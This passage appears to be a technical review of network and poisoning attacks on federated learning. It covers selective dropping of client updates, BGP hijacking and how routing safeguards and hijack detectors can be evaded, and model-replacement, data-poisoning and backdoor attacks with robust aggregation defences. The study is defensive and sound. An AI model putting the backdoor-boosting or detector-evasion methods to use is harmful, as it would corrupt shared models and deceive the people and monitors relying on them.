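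An overlay is much less useful against an attacker at the client's own internet provider, the position that most concerns Severi and colleagues. Every copy of a message must cross the provider's network before reaching a relay, so the attacker can drop them all. Andersen and colleagues' results from May 2001 show the same limit for accidental failures. Paths that share no relays can still share the client's home router, access link and provider.

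A second connection avoids this problem if it uses a different provider. A hospital can buy one, and many phones already have both home broadband and mobile data. Google's 2019 system used only unmetered connections, but a phone could use mobile data for a small update after several failed uploads. The client might then not need an overlay, because its second connection could reach the server directly.

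A client with only one connection can try to hide where its traffic is going. Apostolaki and colleagues suggest connecting to relays through a virtual private network (VPN) or another intermediary, so that the attacker cannot identify relay traffic by its address. A provider that wanted to block the updates would then have to recognise them by size and timing, or block the whole VPN. Blocking the VPN would be more noticeable, but that might not deter a government that already restricts VPNs.

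An overlay that waits for an outage before changing paths may also miss a selective attack. Andersen and colleagues' hosts detect outages with separate test packets, which an attacker can let through, as it can with ping packets. The attacker can also keep losses below the detection threshold. However, Andersen and colleagues let each application define its own faults, so a training application could change paths whenever the server fails to confirm an update. Sending copies along several paths from the start removes the need to detect the attack.

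An overlay also gives the attacker new places to interfere, because a compromised relay can drop updates. If three of 20 relays are compromised and a client picks one at random, it has a 15% chance of picking a compromised relay. If the client instead sends copies through three different relays chosen at random, the attacker can block the update only if all three are compromised, which has a probability of 1 in 1,140.

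The extra copies also make the client easier to watch. The chance that at least one compromised relay handles the update rises from 15% to about 40%. That relay cannot read an encrypted update, but it can record that the client took part in the round, which helps an attacker score clients. Dummy updates would hide the client's participation but add still more traffic.

Overlays do not protect against endpoint poisoning, and sending a poisoned update along several paths only makes it more likely to arrive. Fair sharing limits how much traffic a malicious client can send, but it does not stop a poisoned update, because the update is no larger than an honest one.

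## Securing internet routing

Secured routing lets networks check the route announcements they receive from one another. It aims to keep attackers off the path between a client and the server, whereas overlays help a client get around an attacker already on that path. Secured routing can stop a distant network from diverting training traffic, but it cannot control what a network that belongs on the path does with the packets it carries.

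### How routes spread

Autonomous systems exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces its blocks of addresses, known as prefixes, to its neighbours. A neighbour that accepts an announcement can pass it on after adding its own number to the front of the AS path, the list of networks the announcement has travelled through. This exchange of messages is the control plane. Routers use the results to fill their forwarding tables, then forward packets according to those tables, which is the data plane.

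The number after the slash in a prefix is the number of leading bits that all its addresses share. The prefix 100.0.0.0/16 contains 65,536 addresses, and 100.0.0.0/17 contains the first half of them. A router with routes for both prefixes uses the more specific one, the /17, for every address it covers.

BGP has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true, so any network can hijack a prefix by claiming it when it belongs to someone else. If the hijacker announces the same prefix as the real holder, the two routes compete and the hijacker attracts about half the traffic on average. If it announces more specific prefixes, such as the two /17s that make up a /16, it attracts all the traffic. Many networks ignore prefixes longer than /24, which is 256 addresses, so a server in a /24 is mostly safe from this method. A hijack cannot divert traffic that stays inside a single network.

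The hijacker can drop the diverted packets or, if it keeps a working route to the real destination, forward them. Forwarding them makes the hijack an interception, and the victims' connections stay open.

### Hijacking Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a useful comparison because researchers have measured how hijacks affect it. In *Hijacking Bitcoin*, Apostolaki, Zohar and Vanbever (2016) hijacked six of their own Bitcoin machines on the live internet. The machines' real network announced its prefix from Amsterdam, and the mock attacker announced a more specific prefix from Cornell University. In 30 trials, over half of the connections moved to the attacker within 20 seconds and all of them within 90. The attacker forwarded the traffic, so the connections survived with a longer delay.

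They also estimated how many prefixes an attacker would need to hijack to cut groups of Bitcoin miners off from everyone else. Isolating one group with 47% of Bitcoin's computing power would take only 39. Isolating another group with 30% would take 83, because its machines were spread over more networks.

Hijacks seemed to be common. In each month from October 2015 to March 2016, Apostolaki and colleagues counted hundreds of thousands of suspicious events, which diverted traffic for at least 100 Bitcoin machines. But they counted any prefix whose origin differed from the previous month's, so the counts probably include innocent changes and mistakes.

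### Hijacking a training server

A federated learning server is an easier target than Bitcoin because all the clients send their updates to one place. Hijacking a single prefix might be enough to intercept them. The attacker could forward most of the traffic and drop only a few clients' connections.

A hijack could also let the attacker see more clients. Severi and colleagues found that dropping is less effective when the attacker sees only some of the clients. An attacker who diverts all traffic to the server can see every client outside the server's own network and record which ones take part in each round.

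The attacker's main difficulty is keeping the hijack going. In Severi and colleagues' encrypted experiments, the attacker watched for 30 rounds before blocking anyone. At two or three minutes per round, as in Google's 2019 system, that would take 60 to 90 minutes, and a 200-round run about seven to ten hours. The three well-known incidents that Apostolaki and colleagues mention lasted between two and nine hours before engineers resolved them. A hijack might last long enough to damage a short run, but probably not a 3,000-round run like Google's keyboard training, which would take at least four days at that pace.

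The attacker could instead hijack the clients' prefixes. The server's replies would then not reach the clients, and the uploads would stall. But the smallest prefix that most networks accept has 256 addresses, so each hijack could also disconnect up to 255 neighbours, who might complain.

### Checking the origin

Suppose network S hosts the training server and buys its internet connection from provider P. The attacker controls network X, a customer of another provider, Q. P and Q exchange traffic directly as peers. In the simplest attack, X announces S's prefix as its own.

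The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of certificates that tie address blocks to their holders, can expose this false claim. S uses its certificate to sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which names the network allowed to originate the prefix and the most specific announcement allowed. Other networks can then perform route origin validation, which compares each announcement with the published ROAs. Q would find that only S may originate the prefix, and would reject X's route. If S had not published a ROA, Q would normally accept the route.

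The number of prefixes with ROAs has grown quickly. In February 2026, ROAs confirmed the origin of 60.3% of IPv4 routes worldwide, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China's coverage then rose from 4% to 81% between April and July. On July 26, ROAs covered 67.16% of all announced prefixes, according to figures from the network operator Hurricane Electric in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

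Fewer networks check the announcements. In *Beyond origin validation*, Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues (2026) cite a study of more than 28,000 autonomous systems in which 36.2% had no origin validation and 12.3% had full protection. Such figures don't show exactly which networks do the checking. Chung (2026) explains that the RoVista project measures origin validation by testing whether machines in a network can exchange traffic with prefixes whose routes are invalid. If they can't, either the network or its provider may be filtering those routes.

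Some of the largest networks, which carry traffic for many others, do filter out invalid routes. Kentik found that such routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. X could therefore still divert some of the clients' traffic by announcing a false origin, but probably not most of it.

### Forging the origin

Origin validation checks only the last network on the AS path, the one that supposedly made the first announcement. X can pass this check by announcing the path "X, S", as if S were its customer. The path has the correct origin, although S has no connection to X.

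Attackers have used this method to steal money. In August 2022, a hijacker announced 256 Amazon addresses that the cryptocurrency service Celer Bridge relied on and listed an Amazon network as the origin. As Ipregistry explains, Amazon's ROA allowed announcements as specific as a /24, so the forged route passed origin validation. The hijack lasted about two and a half hours, and the thieves took roughly $235,000.

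A stricter ROA would have made the attack harder. If S's ROA allows only the prefix that S really announces, X cannot use a more specific one and has to compete with the real route.

### Signing every step

BGPsec, an extension to BGP, protects the whole path. *BGPsec Protocol Specification* (Lepinski and Sriram, 2017) requires each network to sign the announcement before passing it on, and the signature covers the number of the next network. S signs an announcement to P, and P signs it again for Q. X cannot produce a valid path "X, S" because S never signed an announcement to X.

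BGPsec does not show whether S was entitled to announce the prefix, so networks need to use it together with origin validation. BGPsec also does not prevent route leaks, in which a network passes on a real, correctly signed route to a neighbour that should not get it. Suppose C, a small customer of both P and Q, learns the route to S from P and announces it to Q. Networks usually prefer routes through their own customers, so Q may start sending its traffic for the training server through C.

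Almost no networks use BGPsec. Servillo and colleagues point out that if one network on the path does not support it, every network after that one receives the announcement without signatures. Until nearly every network has adopted BGPsec, those that have must accept unsigned announcements or lose contact with most of the internet, so X can leave its announcement unsigned.

### Checking who sells to whom

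Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is easier to introduce gradually. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, also through the RPKI. Other networks compare AS paths with these lists, so no one has to sign individual announcements.

The check relies on how networks normally pay for transit. Starting from the origin, a proper path climbs from customer to provider, may cross one link between peers, and then descends from provider to customer. A path that descends and then climbs again means that a customer is carrying traffic between its providers, which is a leak or a forgery. Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, turn this into a simple test. A path is invalid if

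u + d < N

where N is the number of networks on the path, u is the number in the longest climb from the origin that the published lists allow, and d is the number in the longest descent to the receiver. If the route arrives from a customer or a peer, the path should only climb, so d is zero.

In the example, Q can apply the test to three routes:

- The real route arrives from its peer P as "P, S". S lists P as a provider, so u = 2 and N = 2. Q accepts the route.
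- The forged route arrives from X as "X, S". S does not list X, so the climb stops at S. With u = 1 and N = 2, Q rejects the route.
- The leaked route arrives from C as "C, P, S". The climb from S to P is fine, but P does not list C as a provider. With u = 2 and N = 3, Q rejects the route.

X could try the longer path "X, P, S". Q would also reject this if P had published its list, since P would not have named X. If P had not published a list, Q would classify the route as "unknown", and Azimov and colleagues recommend treating unknown routes like valid ones. APNIC (2026) notes that the extra step makes the forged route less attractive because networks prefer shorter paths. This may not help at Q, which usually prefers a customer's route whatever its length.

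ASPA also does not catch X when X announces the prefix as its own, because the path "X" contains no false link, so ASPA must be used with origin validation. Its guarantee against forged origins applies only to routes that arrive from customers or peers. A small provider that receives a forged route from its own provider may be unable to recognise it, and so depends on larger networks to reject such routes first.

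A provider can also forge routes to its direct or indirect customers, and ASPA may not detect it. Azimov and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the customer could sue or leave. That is reasonable for an ordinary commercial provider, but less so for one acting on a government's orders, as in Severi and colleagues' example of censorship.

ASPA is still new. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 87 networks with published provider lists at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later. Ipregistry counted 2,229 as of July 26, 2026, or 2.54% of the 87,892 networks in the global routing system. According to APNIC, few networks were checking routes against the lists. In August, Azimov and colleagues' specification had its working group's support but was not yet a published standard.

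It could be useful well before everyone adopts it. Servillo and colleagues report an estimate that adoption by well-placed networks could cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%. They also mention a survey of 100 operators suggesting that partial path validation works well if networks prefer secure routes, but much less well if they prefer short ones.

### Watching for hijacks

Since most networks do not yet check paths, some researchers try to detect hijacks from public records of BGP announcements, collected by monitors that receive routes from hundreds of networks. A forged route such as "X, S" usually stands out because it contains a link that no one has seen before.

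*Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?*, by Giaconia, Tran and colleagues (2025), shows how an attacker can exploit this kind of detection. One system they studied, DFOH, keeps about 300 days of links and uses machine learning to judge whether each new link is plausible, based partly on whether the two networks have facilities in the same places.

The attacker prepares by announcing part of its own address space with a false origin, chosen from networks near the intended victim. DFOH sometimes accepts the resulting fake links as real and records them. A later link between the attacker and the victim then looks less surprising.

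Giaconia and colleagues simulated 1,000 attackers, each trying to hijack every other network. After this preparation, more than 100 of them could hijack over 80% of the other networks without detection, while about 400 succeeded against fewer than 40%. About 15% of the attackers needed no fake links because DFOH already missed their hijacks, 14% needed one and 28% needed two.

They also tested BEAM, which raises an alarm when a path changes by more than a threshold calculated from recent changes. An attacker can raise this threshold by making a series of announcements that each change the path by just less than the threshold. For most of the five simulated attackers, ten such announcements raised it by about 5%, which let them hijack another 10% of prefixes without detection. Both experiments were simulations, so they do not show how often an attacker would succeed against a live system.

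This criticism applies mainly to detectors that try to protect the whole internet. S knows its own neighbours, so it would immediately recognise the announcement "X, S" as false if it saw it. Giaconia and colleagues accept that ARTEMIS, a system that combines public data with a network's own routing information, can detect attacks on participating networks' prefixes. But a monitor has to receive the false route first, and the network's engineers still have to get other operators to remove that route.

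### Letting the sender choose the path

SCION is an alternative to BGP in which the sender chooses the path. According to slides presented at the IETF, the main standards body for internet protocols, each hop authenticates the path. X cannot divert traffic with a false announcement because it cannot authorise a path on behalf of S or P. A sender can also avoid a network it does not trust if it has another path.

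SCION is still small outside a few specialised networks. Zaschke (2026), in *SCION*, reported 242 registered autonomous systems in April 2026, 98 of them publicly reachable from ETH Zurich. The median number of paths to these 98 systems was 204, although many of the paths probably shared some networks.

SCION has been more successful in closed groups. According to SCION (2026), Switzerland's interbank network uses it to process 5.1 million payments a day, worth 220 billion Swiss francs. Another SCION network connects Swiss hospitals and more than 50,000 doctors. Hospitals that train a model together could use a network like this, but phones spread across ordinary internet providers could not.

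### When a provider drops five clients

Now suppose that nobody announces a false route. P is S's real provider, and S has listed it as one. All the clients' updates pass through P, which delivers most of them but drops the connections of five chosen clients.

The table compares this attack with the earlier ones. It assumes that every network involved has adopted the safeguard in question.

| Attack | Origin validation | BGPsec | ASPA | Hijack monitoring | SCION |
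|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X claims S's prefix as its own | Blocks it | Needs origin validation as well | Misses it | Usually detects it | Blocks it |
| X forges a path ending in S | Misses it | Blocks it | Usually blocks it | Sometimes detects it | Blocks it |
| C leaks a real route | Misses it | Misses it | Usually blocks it | Sometimes detects it | Sender can avoid C |
| P drops five clients' connections | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, but a sender may have a path without P |

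None of the safeguards catches P, because they all check whether a route is legitimate, and P announces a legitimate one. Detecting the loss requires measuring the traffic itself, as path monitoring does.

Traffic can take a different path from the one announced even without an attack. *Considerations in Validating the Path in BGP*, a memo by White and Akyol (2008), gives the example of a network with two routes to the same destination. The network announces the first to its neighbours, but an administrator has manually set its routers to use the second. Traffic therefore doesn't follow the announced path, even though that path exists and every network on it is genuine. White and Akyol conclude that BGP cannot guarantee that packets follow the announced path, which they call "forwarding consistency", because each router chooses independently where to send them.

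This was still true in 2026. Servillo and colleagues call the gap between announced routes and actual forwarding the most difficult technical problem in the field. They mention two experimental proposals that try to close it, FC-BGP and SBAS. Even a system that could confirm which networks a packet crossed would not force those networks to deliver it.

*Toward a Taxonomy and Attacker Model for Secure Routing Protocols* (Hollick, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes attackers who manipulate routing information from those who drop, delay or divert the packets passing through them. X is the first kind, attacking the control plane, and P is the second, attacking the data plane. P is also an insider with its own valid keys, so cryptography that keeps outsiders from forging messages does not stop it.

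Hollick and colleagues argue that the most effective attacks target the control plane. They propose measuring an attacker by its "reach", meaning how far beyond its own equipment it can influence routing. A hijack can have global reach, but they add that dropping packets can, in a sense, have unlimited reach. Distributed learning is a good example. P has little reach in routing terms, since it drops five clients' connections and changes no other network's routes. But the server sends the resulting model to every client, so the damage can spread to users whose traffic never went near P.

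### Fewer possible attackers

Severi and colleagues' doubts about secured routing are therefore justified for an attacker already on the path, but less convincing for one who has to get there first. Without routing security, any of the roughly 88,000 networks on the internet could try to divert updates. If false announcements no longer worked, the attacker would have to be on a client's path already or gain control of a network that was.

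Goldberg estimates that a typical path crosses about four providers. A system with 60 clients, as in most of Severi and colleagues' experiments, would depend on at most about 240 providers, and probably far fewer because the paths overlap near the server. That is less than 0.3% of all networks. Many of these providers would also carry traffic from only a few clients, which makes it harder to work out whose updates to drop.

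Large transit networks are an exception. Apostolaki and colleagues calculated that Hurricane Electric alone was on the path of 32% of possible Bitcoin connections, and that three networks together could intercept more than 60%. A provider next to the training server, such as P, might carry every client's traffic without hijacking any routes.

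## Poisoned updates and tampering in transit

Authentication stops network attacks that alter an honest client's update on its way to the server, but it doesn't stop a malicious client from sending a harmful update of its own.

### Altering updates on the way

Severi and colleagues say that federated learning typically uses IPsec, HTTPS or encryption in the application itself. IPsec and HTTPS normally authenticate data as well as encrypting it, so an attacker who alters an update achieves no more than one who drops it.

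Several recent papers nevertheless study attackers whose altered updates get through. These attacks work only if the channel lacks authentication or the attacker has stolen the keys.

In *Thermo-FL*, Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker on unsecured wireless or public links. They fine-tuned a small language model on two Nvidia Jetson computers, with a laptop as the server, and added random noise to the updates in transit. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 23.3% to 0% with ordinary averaging, and from 24.6% to 18.7% with their own checks at the server.

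Shrestha and colleagues' server rejects updates that are unusually large or that point away from the recent direction of training, then limits extreme values in the rest. The size check probably did nothing in this test, so the other steps must have provided the protection. In the paper's simulations, the check allowed an update to exceed the median size by 2.5 times the typical deviation. With only two updates, the larger one is always one deviation above the median, so it always passes. The researchers say their method does not replace secure transport or client authentication.

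*SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) studies cars that jointly train a model to recognise distracted drivers. The attacker intercepts updates and tries to replace them. The defence adds noise during training to protect drivers' privacy, then encrypts the largest values in each update with homomorphic encryption, so the server can add them up without decrypting them.

The table gives the model's accuracy on ten types of driver behaviour, for which guessing would score about 10%. In the last column, two of the six clients were malicious.

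| Method | No attack | Tampering in transit | Poisoning by clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 93.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Noise only | 80.0% | 10.4% | 74.0% |
| Selective encryption only | 95.8% | 95.0% | 14.0% |
| Noise and selective encryption | 82.2% | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.4% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Encryption alone prevented nearly all the damage from tampering but hardly any from poisoning, since a malicious client encrypts its update like any other. Why it worked against tampering is less clear, because Gül and colleagues describe an attacker who can encrypt a replacement update with the same public key that the clients use. Their server also discards a round if the model's loss on clean test data moves more than three standard deviations from its average, and this check may have prevented some of the damage.

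The trimmed mean did best under both attacks without encrypting anything. For each parameter, it ignores the highest and lowest values that the clients send and averages the rest. It took about as long as ordinary averaging, while combining noise with encryption took about 25 times as long, mainly because of the noise.

*RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) applies the trimmed mean to peer-to-peer learning over links without cryptographic protection. The attacker can change everything that arrives over up to *b* of each machine's incoming links, and can switch links at any time. If *b* = 4, a machine with 25 neighbours discards the four highest and four lowest values it receives for each parameter, then averages the remaining 17 with its own. The machines repeat this exchange several times before each training step.

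Fang and colleagues tested the method on 50 machines that learned to recognise handwritten digits. A method without trimming reached 88.2% accuracy but performed much worse when the attacker altered a single link. With trimming, altering four links reduced accuracy by only about 0.7 percentage points. This test was much milder than the attack the method is meant to withstand, because the attacker altered only four of about 600 links in the network, whereas the theory allows for four at every machine.

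The same analysis covers malicious machines, because a machine that sends false updates has the same effect on its neighbours as an attacker who alters everything an honest machine sends.

### Poison from a genuine client

An attacker who controls a client also controls its keys, so the client's poisoned updates carry valid authentication codes. Only the content of the updates is wrong, and network defences do not check content.

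*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples, for instance by labelling pictures of trucks as cars, and the client then trains on them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training process or the update itself.

Either method can ruin the model's accuracy on every class or on just one. It can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor, because the model works normally on inputs without the pattern.

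### Model replacement and clipping

One client among many normally has little influence on an average. Model replacement gets around this by making the malicious update larger. The attacker first trains the model it wants, θ*, for example on data in which every 0 has the label of another digit. It then takes the difference between θ* and the current global model, θₜ₋₁, and multiplies it by a boosting factor, β:

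malicious update = β × (θ* − θₜ₋₁)

The server adds up the m updates it receives and multiplies the sum by η/m, where η is its learning rate. Late in training, the honest updates are small or cancel out, so the new model is roughly

θₜ ≈ θₜ₋₁ + (ηβ/m) × (θ* − θₜ₋₁)

Severi and colleagues set η to 0.25 and m to 10 in their experiments, so the server divides each update by 40. A boosting factor of 40 would replace the global model with the attacker's in a single round. The experiments used a factor of 10, which moves the global model a quarter of the way toward the attacker's each time the server picks a malicious client.

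Clipping is a simple countermeasure. The server sets a maximum size, C, and shrinks any update that exceeds it:

clipped update = min(1, C / ‖U‖) × U

Here U is the update and ‖U‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Suppose C is 1 and a typical update has a length of 0.8. If an attacker boosts a malicious update of that length tenfold, its length grows to 8, and the server then shrinks it to 1, so boosting increases the attacker's influence by 25% instead of 900%.

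Clipping limits an update's size but does not change its direction, so a poisoned update of ordinary size passes through unchanged. An attacker who can no longer outweigh the honest clients with oversized updates needs more malicious clients or fewer honest ones.

### Combining poisoning with dropping

An attacker on the network can drop honest clients' updates so that fewer honest clients contribute to the model. Severi and colleagues tested dropping combined with poisoning on handwritten digits from EMNIST, divided among 100 clients, 15 of which held the target digit. When updates were not clipped, poisoning did more damage than dropping, even if the attacker knew from the start whose updates to drop.

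They then clipped every update to a length of 1. The table gives the accuracy on the target digit when the traffic was unencrypted.

| Attack | Accuracy on the target digit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Seven clients dropped | 59% |
| Seven clients poisoned | 66% |
| Seven dropped and seven poisoned | 40% |

The two attacks caused declines of 21 and 14 percentage points separately and 40 points when combined, five more than their sum. With only four trials, the extra five points could be chance. But the experiment shows that clipping, which protects well against boosted updates, leaves a model vulnerable to an attacker who can also drop traffic.

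Blocking honest updates makes poisoning more effective because honest updates dilute the poisoned ones. Suppose 15 honest clients teach the model to recognise a 0 and seven malicious clients teach it to call a 0 something else. The honest clients outnumber the malicious ones by more than two to one, but if the attacker blocks seven honest clients, only eight remain against the seven malicious ones. Clipping makes these numbers matter more because clients can't make up for being outnumbered by sending larger updates.

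Dropping updates also gives each remaining update slightly more weight. If ten of 100 clients take part in each round, blocking seven of the 100 removes an average of 0.7 updates per round and raises the weight of the others by about 8%.

After 50 rounds of training, dropping seemed to do more harm than poisoning, because a model can't start to learn a class without some examples of it. The difference shrank later.

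On the text dataset DBPedia, dropping five clients' unencrypted updates cut accuracy on one class from 87% to 17%, and adding five poisoning clients reduced it to zero. Poisoning also strengthened the attack when the attacker could see only some of the clients.

Encryption would probably weaken the combined attack on EMNIST, since it made the right clients much harder to find there. A network defence that delivered every blocked update would undo the dropping and bring accuracy in the EMNIST experiment back to about 66%. The server would have to deal with the remaining loss.

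### Backdoors in peer-to-peer learning

When there is no server, a malicious machine sends its poisoned updates only to its neighbours, which pass on the effects through their own updates. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, tested how far a backdoor could spread through 60 machines with an average of 12 neighbours each. Three of the machines were malicious. They added the backdoor pattern to half of their pictures of digits and multiplied their updates by ten.

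The attacker used PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links, to choose well-connected machines. By the end of training, the machines' models classified 97% of normal pictures correctly but gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99% of pictures with the pattern.

Well-connected positions mainly made the attack faster. When accuracy was in the low 90s, malicious machines in these positions were about twice as successful as those in random ones. By the time accuracy reached 97%, the attack was highly successful wherever the machines were. An attacker who could see and choose from only a fifth of the network still achieved 98%. Networks where a few hubs had many more connections than the rest were the most vulnerable, because the attacker could take over the hubs.

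Syros and colleagues also randomly cut two, four or six of each machine's links to its neighbours. The missing updates generally helped the attacker while the models were 80% to 90% accurate, but not once they had reached 95%, when the backdoor was already working well. An attacker on the network could choose to cut links between honest machines and leave the malicious machines connected, which would probably help the attack more than random cuts.

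With the trimmed mean, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time in this setting. Each machine discarded only the highest and lowest value for each parameter, while six of the 60 machines were malicious in the defence tests. A machine with 12 neighbours would have 1.2 malicious ones on average even if the attacker had chosen positions at random, and this attacker had chosen well-connected ones, so many machines probably had more malicious neighbours than the trimming could handle. Fang and colleagues' method avoids this by trimming as many values at each end as there could be bad links, but a machine then needs more than twice that many neighbours.

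With ordinary clipping, a limit of 0.25 reduced the backdoor's success to 40% but also made the models much less accurate. Limits of 0.5 and 1 reduced accuracy less but did not stop the backdoor, and at 0.05 the models did not learn properly.

Syros and colleagues solved this with two limits. Each machine clipped its neighbours' updates to 0.1 and its own to 1, so it could learn quickly from its own data, which was more trustworthy, while its neighbours had only a small influence. After 200 rounds, the backdoor's success rate was zero and accuracy was 96%. They chose these limits after trying several values, so another model or dataset might need different ones. A central server cannot use the method directly, because it has no training data of its own that is more trustworthy than the clients' data.

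### Robust aggregation in 2025 and 2026

The trimmed mean is one of many robust aggregation rules, which combine updates so that a few bad ones should not distort the result. Another is the median, which takes the middle value for each parameter. Krum chooses the single update closest to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates.

These rules work well against crude attacks. In Gül and colleagues' test, with two of six clients malicious, Krum kept accuracy at 90.2%, almost as high as the trimmed mean did. But subtler attacks can defeat them. Raj P V and colleagues cite work in which attackers overcame Krum, the trimmed mean and the median with only partial knowledge of the system.

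In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in seven existing defences, including the median and Multi-Krum. They trained an image classifier with a fifth of the clients malicious and a data poisoning rate of only 1.25%. They varied the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples a client processes at once) and the number of passes over the data. In ten of these combinations, an undefended model was more than 80% accurate and its backdoor worked at least 85% of the time. None of the seven defences consistently protected the model across all ten.

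The median and Multi-Krum failed because the poisoned updates were too similar to honest ones. Lower learning rates made this worse by letting the attacker introduce the backdoor in small steps. A defence that works in a published experiment may therefore fail when a model owner trains with different settings.

DROP, the defence that gives the paper its name, has three stages:

- The server sorts each round's updates into two groups by similarity and treats the smaller group as suspicious.
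- It keeps a score for each client over many rounds, and excludes clients that often land in the suspicious group.
- It trains a fresh copy of the model to imitate the average answers of the accepted clients' models on artificial inputs, which should leave any remaining backdoor behind.

The scores are necessary because malicious clients can form a majority in some rounds even when they are a minority overall. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 per round, they outnumber the honest ones in about 10% of rounds. (The paper says about a third, but the inequality behind this figure is wrong.)

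Across the ten combinations, the backdoor worked only 1.93% of the time on average. The last stage takes considerable computing power and needs a small set of clean examples, which the owner of a model trained on private data may not have.

### When honest clients look suspicious

Robust aggregation assumes that honest updates resemble one another. This is less true when clients hold different kinds of data, so an honest client with unusual data can look like an attacker.

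Shrestha and colleagues compared several rules in a larger simulation with uneven data and 80 clients, 16 of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each round. In the attack on GSM8K, malicious clients reversed and tripled their updates. In the attack on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they used a mixture of methods.

| Rule | GSM8K, no attack | GSM8K, attack | BoolQ, no attack | BoolQ, attack |
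|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 33.2% | 24.6% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 32.5% | 29.0% | 69.1% | 59.5% |
| Median | 30.9% | 28.7% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Krum | 24.1% | 10.2% | 68.8% | 60.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 34.3% | 30.9% | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| Thermo-FL | 33.7% | 31.1% | 72.3% | 72.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 27.4% on GSM8K and 62.9% on BoolQ. With Krum, it scored lower on GSM8K after fine-tuning than before, even without an attack, perhaps because Krum used only one of the ten clients' updates each round. Under attack, Krum did worse than no defence. Multi-Krum and Thermo-FL did much better. But Multi-Krum scored higher on BoolQ with an attack than without one, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

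In the peer-to-peer experiments, the backdoor also worked better when the machines held different kinds of data, because fewer honest machines had enough correctly labelled examples to counteract it. The defence with two clipping limits still stopped the backdoor when these differences were moderate, although the models learned more slowly.

Other defences have more difficulty. Syros and colleagues report in *DROP* that stealthy backdoors remain hard to stop when clients' data differ, and that most defences give incomplete protection on complex datasets. Fang and colleagues' mathematical guarantee also weakens when the data differ. Their method can reach the exact solution in the simplest class of problems if all the machines learn from equivalent data. Otherwise it may only get close, and the possible error grows with the differences.

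This is a particular problem for the people whom selective dropping would target. Suppose ten phones each send a value for one parameter, and nine send 0. The tenth phone, which belongs to the round's only speaker of a minority language, sends 0.8 because the model needs to change to understand that language. Ordinary averaging gives 0.08, but the median and the trimmed mean both give 0, the same result as if an attacker had blocked the tenth phone.

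## Who controls the network that training runs on

Severi and colleagues point out that the owner of a federated learning system usually does not control the network, and so might be unable to install network defences. This applies when training runs on phones, but a company that trains in its own data centre mostly does control the network. Even with phones, some defences remain possible because they need only software at the two ends of the path, or relays that the owner can rent.

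### Phones

A phone's update crosses equipment that belongs to several parties. The household owns or rents its router, and the broadband provider and other network operators own the rest of the path to the data centre. On mobile data, the mobile operator runs everything from the radio mast to its connections with other networks. The model owner controls the app at one end and the server at the other, though a small owner may rent the server from a cloud provider.

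The owner can use the app to add loss monitoring or a list of relays to every phone, but cannot give a household a second broadband provider. Dang and colleagues note that clients in systems of this size are hard to vet. A malicious client could report losses that never happened, so the owner cannot fully trust the monitoring.

### Hospitals and banks

Hospitals or banks that train a model together each run their own internal network, but usually depend on a provider to carry traffic outside the building. Dang and colleagues point out that these participants are often identifiable institutions with contractual obligations. A contract could require each hospital to buy a second connection and keep a record of failed uploads. Hospitals could also join a shared network, as Swiss hospitals have done with SCION.

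Other defences become practical when few sites take part in training. Connecting six hospitals to one server takes six private links, and connecting every pair of hospitals takes 15. If an update goes missing, someone can phone the hospital it was due from.

### Training runs over the internet

Some groups train large language models on machines owned by volunteers or small companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews the main runs up to the end of 2025. The table lists two of these runs and two from 2026.

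| Run | Year | Parameters | Participants | How they communicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | Approved participants only | Compressed updates |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | More than 800 machines | Many machines generated reasoning examples for a smaller group that did the training |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | At least 70 in total, 16.9 per round on average | Compressed updates through Cloudflare's storage |
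| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 machines | Direct connections, with averaging on the operator's machines |

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. These runs are still small compared with those of the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated that the largest up to 2025 used about a thousandth of the computing power behind the biggest models, and expected the leading companies to keep using their own data centres.

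Machines powerful enough for Covenant-72B are usually in data centres, so a participant may rent both the machine and its connection. The participant also needs a working path to Cloudflare, which neither it nor the organisers control.

A participant could send a second copy of each update along another path, through a relay, without adding much to a 20-minute round, because the updates are heavily compressed. Each participant sends only one value in 64, using 14 bits for each, which reduces an update from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Uploading one copy would take less than five minutes at 60 megabits per second, the typical home upload speed that Epoch AI gives.

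Selective dropping also threatens these runs less than it threatens federated learning on private data. In Covenant-72B, each participant was assigned part of a collection that was mostly public web text. Blocking a participant therefore removes computing power, but probably not the only examples of a minority language. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, more than the run used, so a spare participant could often replace a blocked one.

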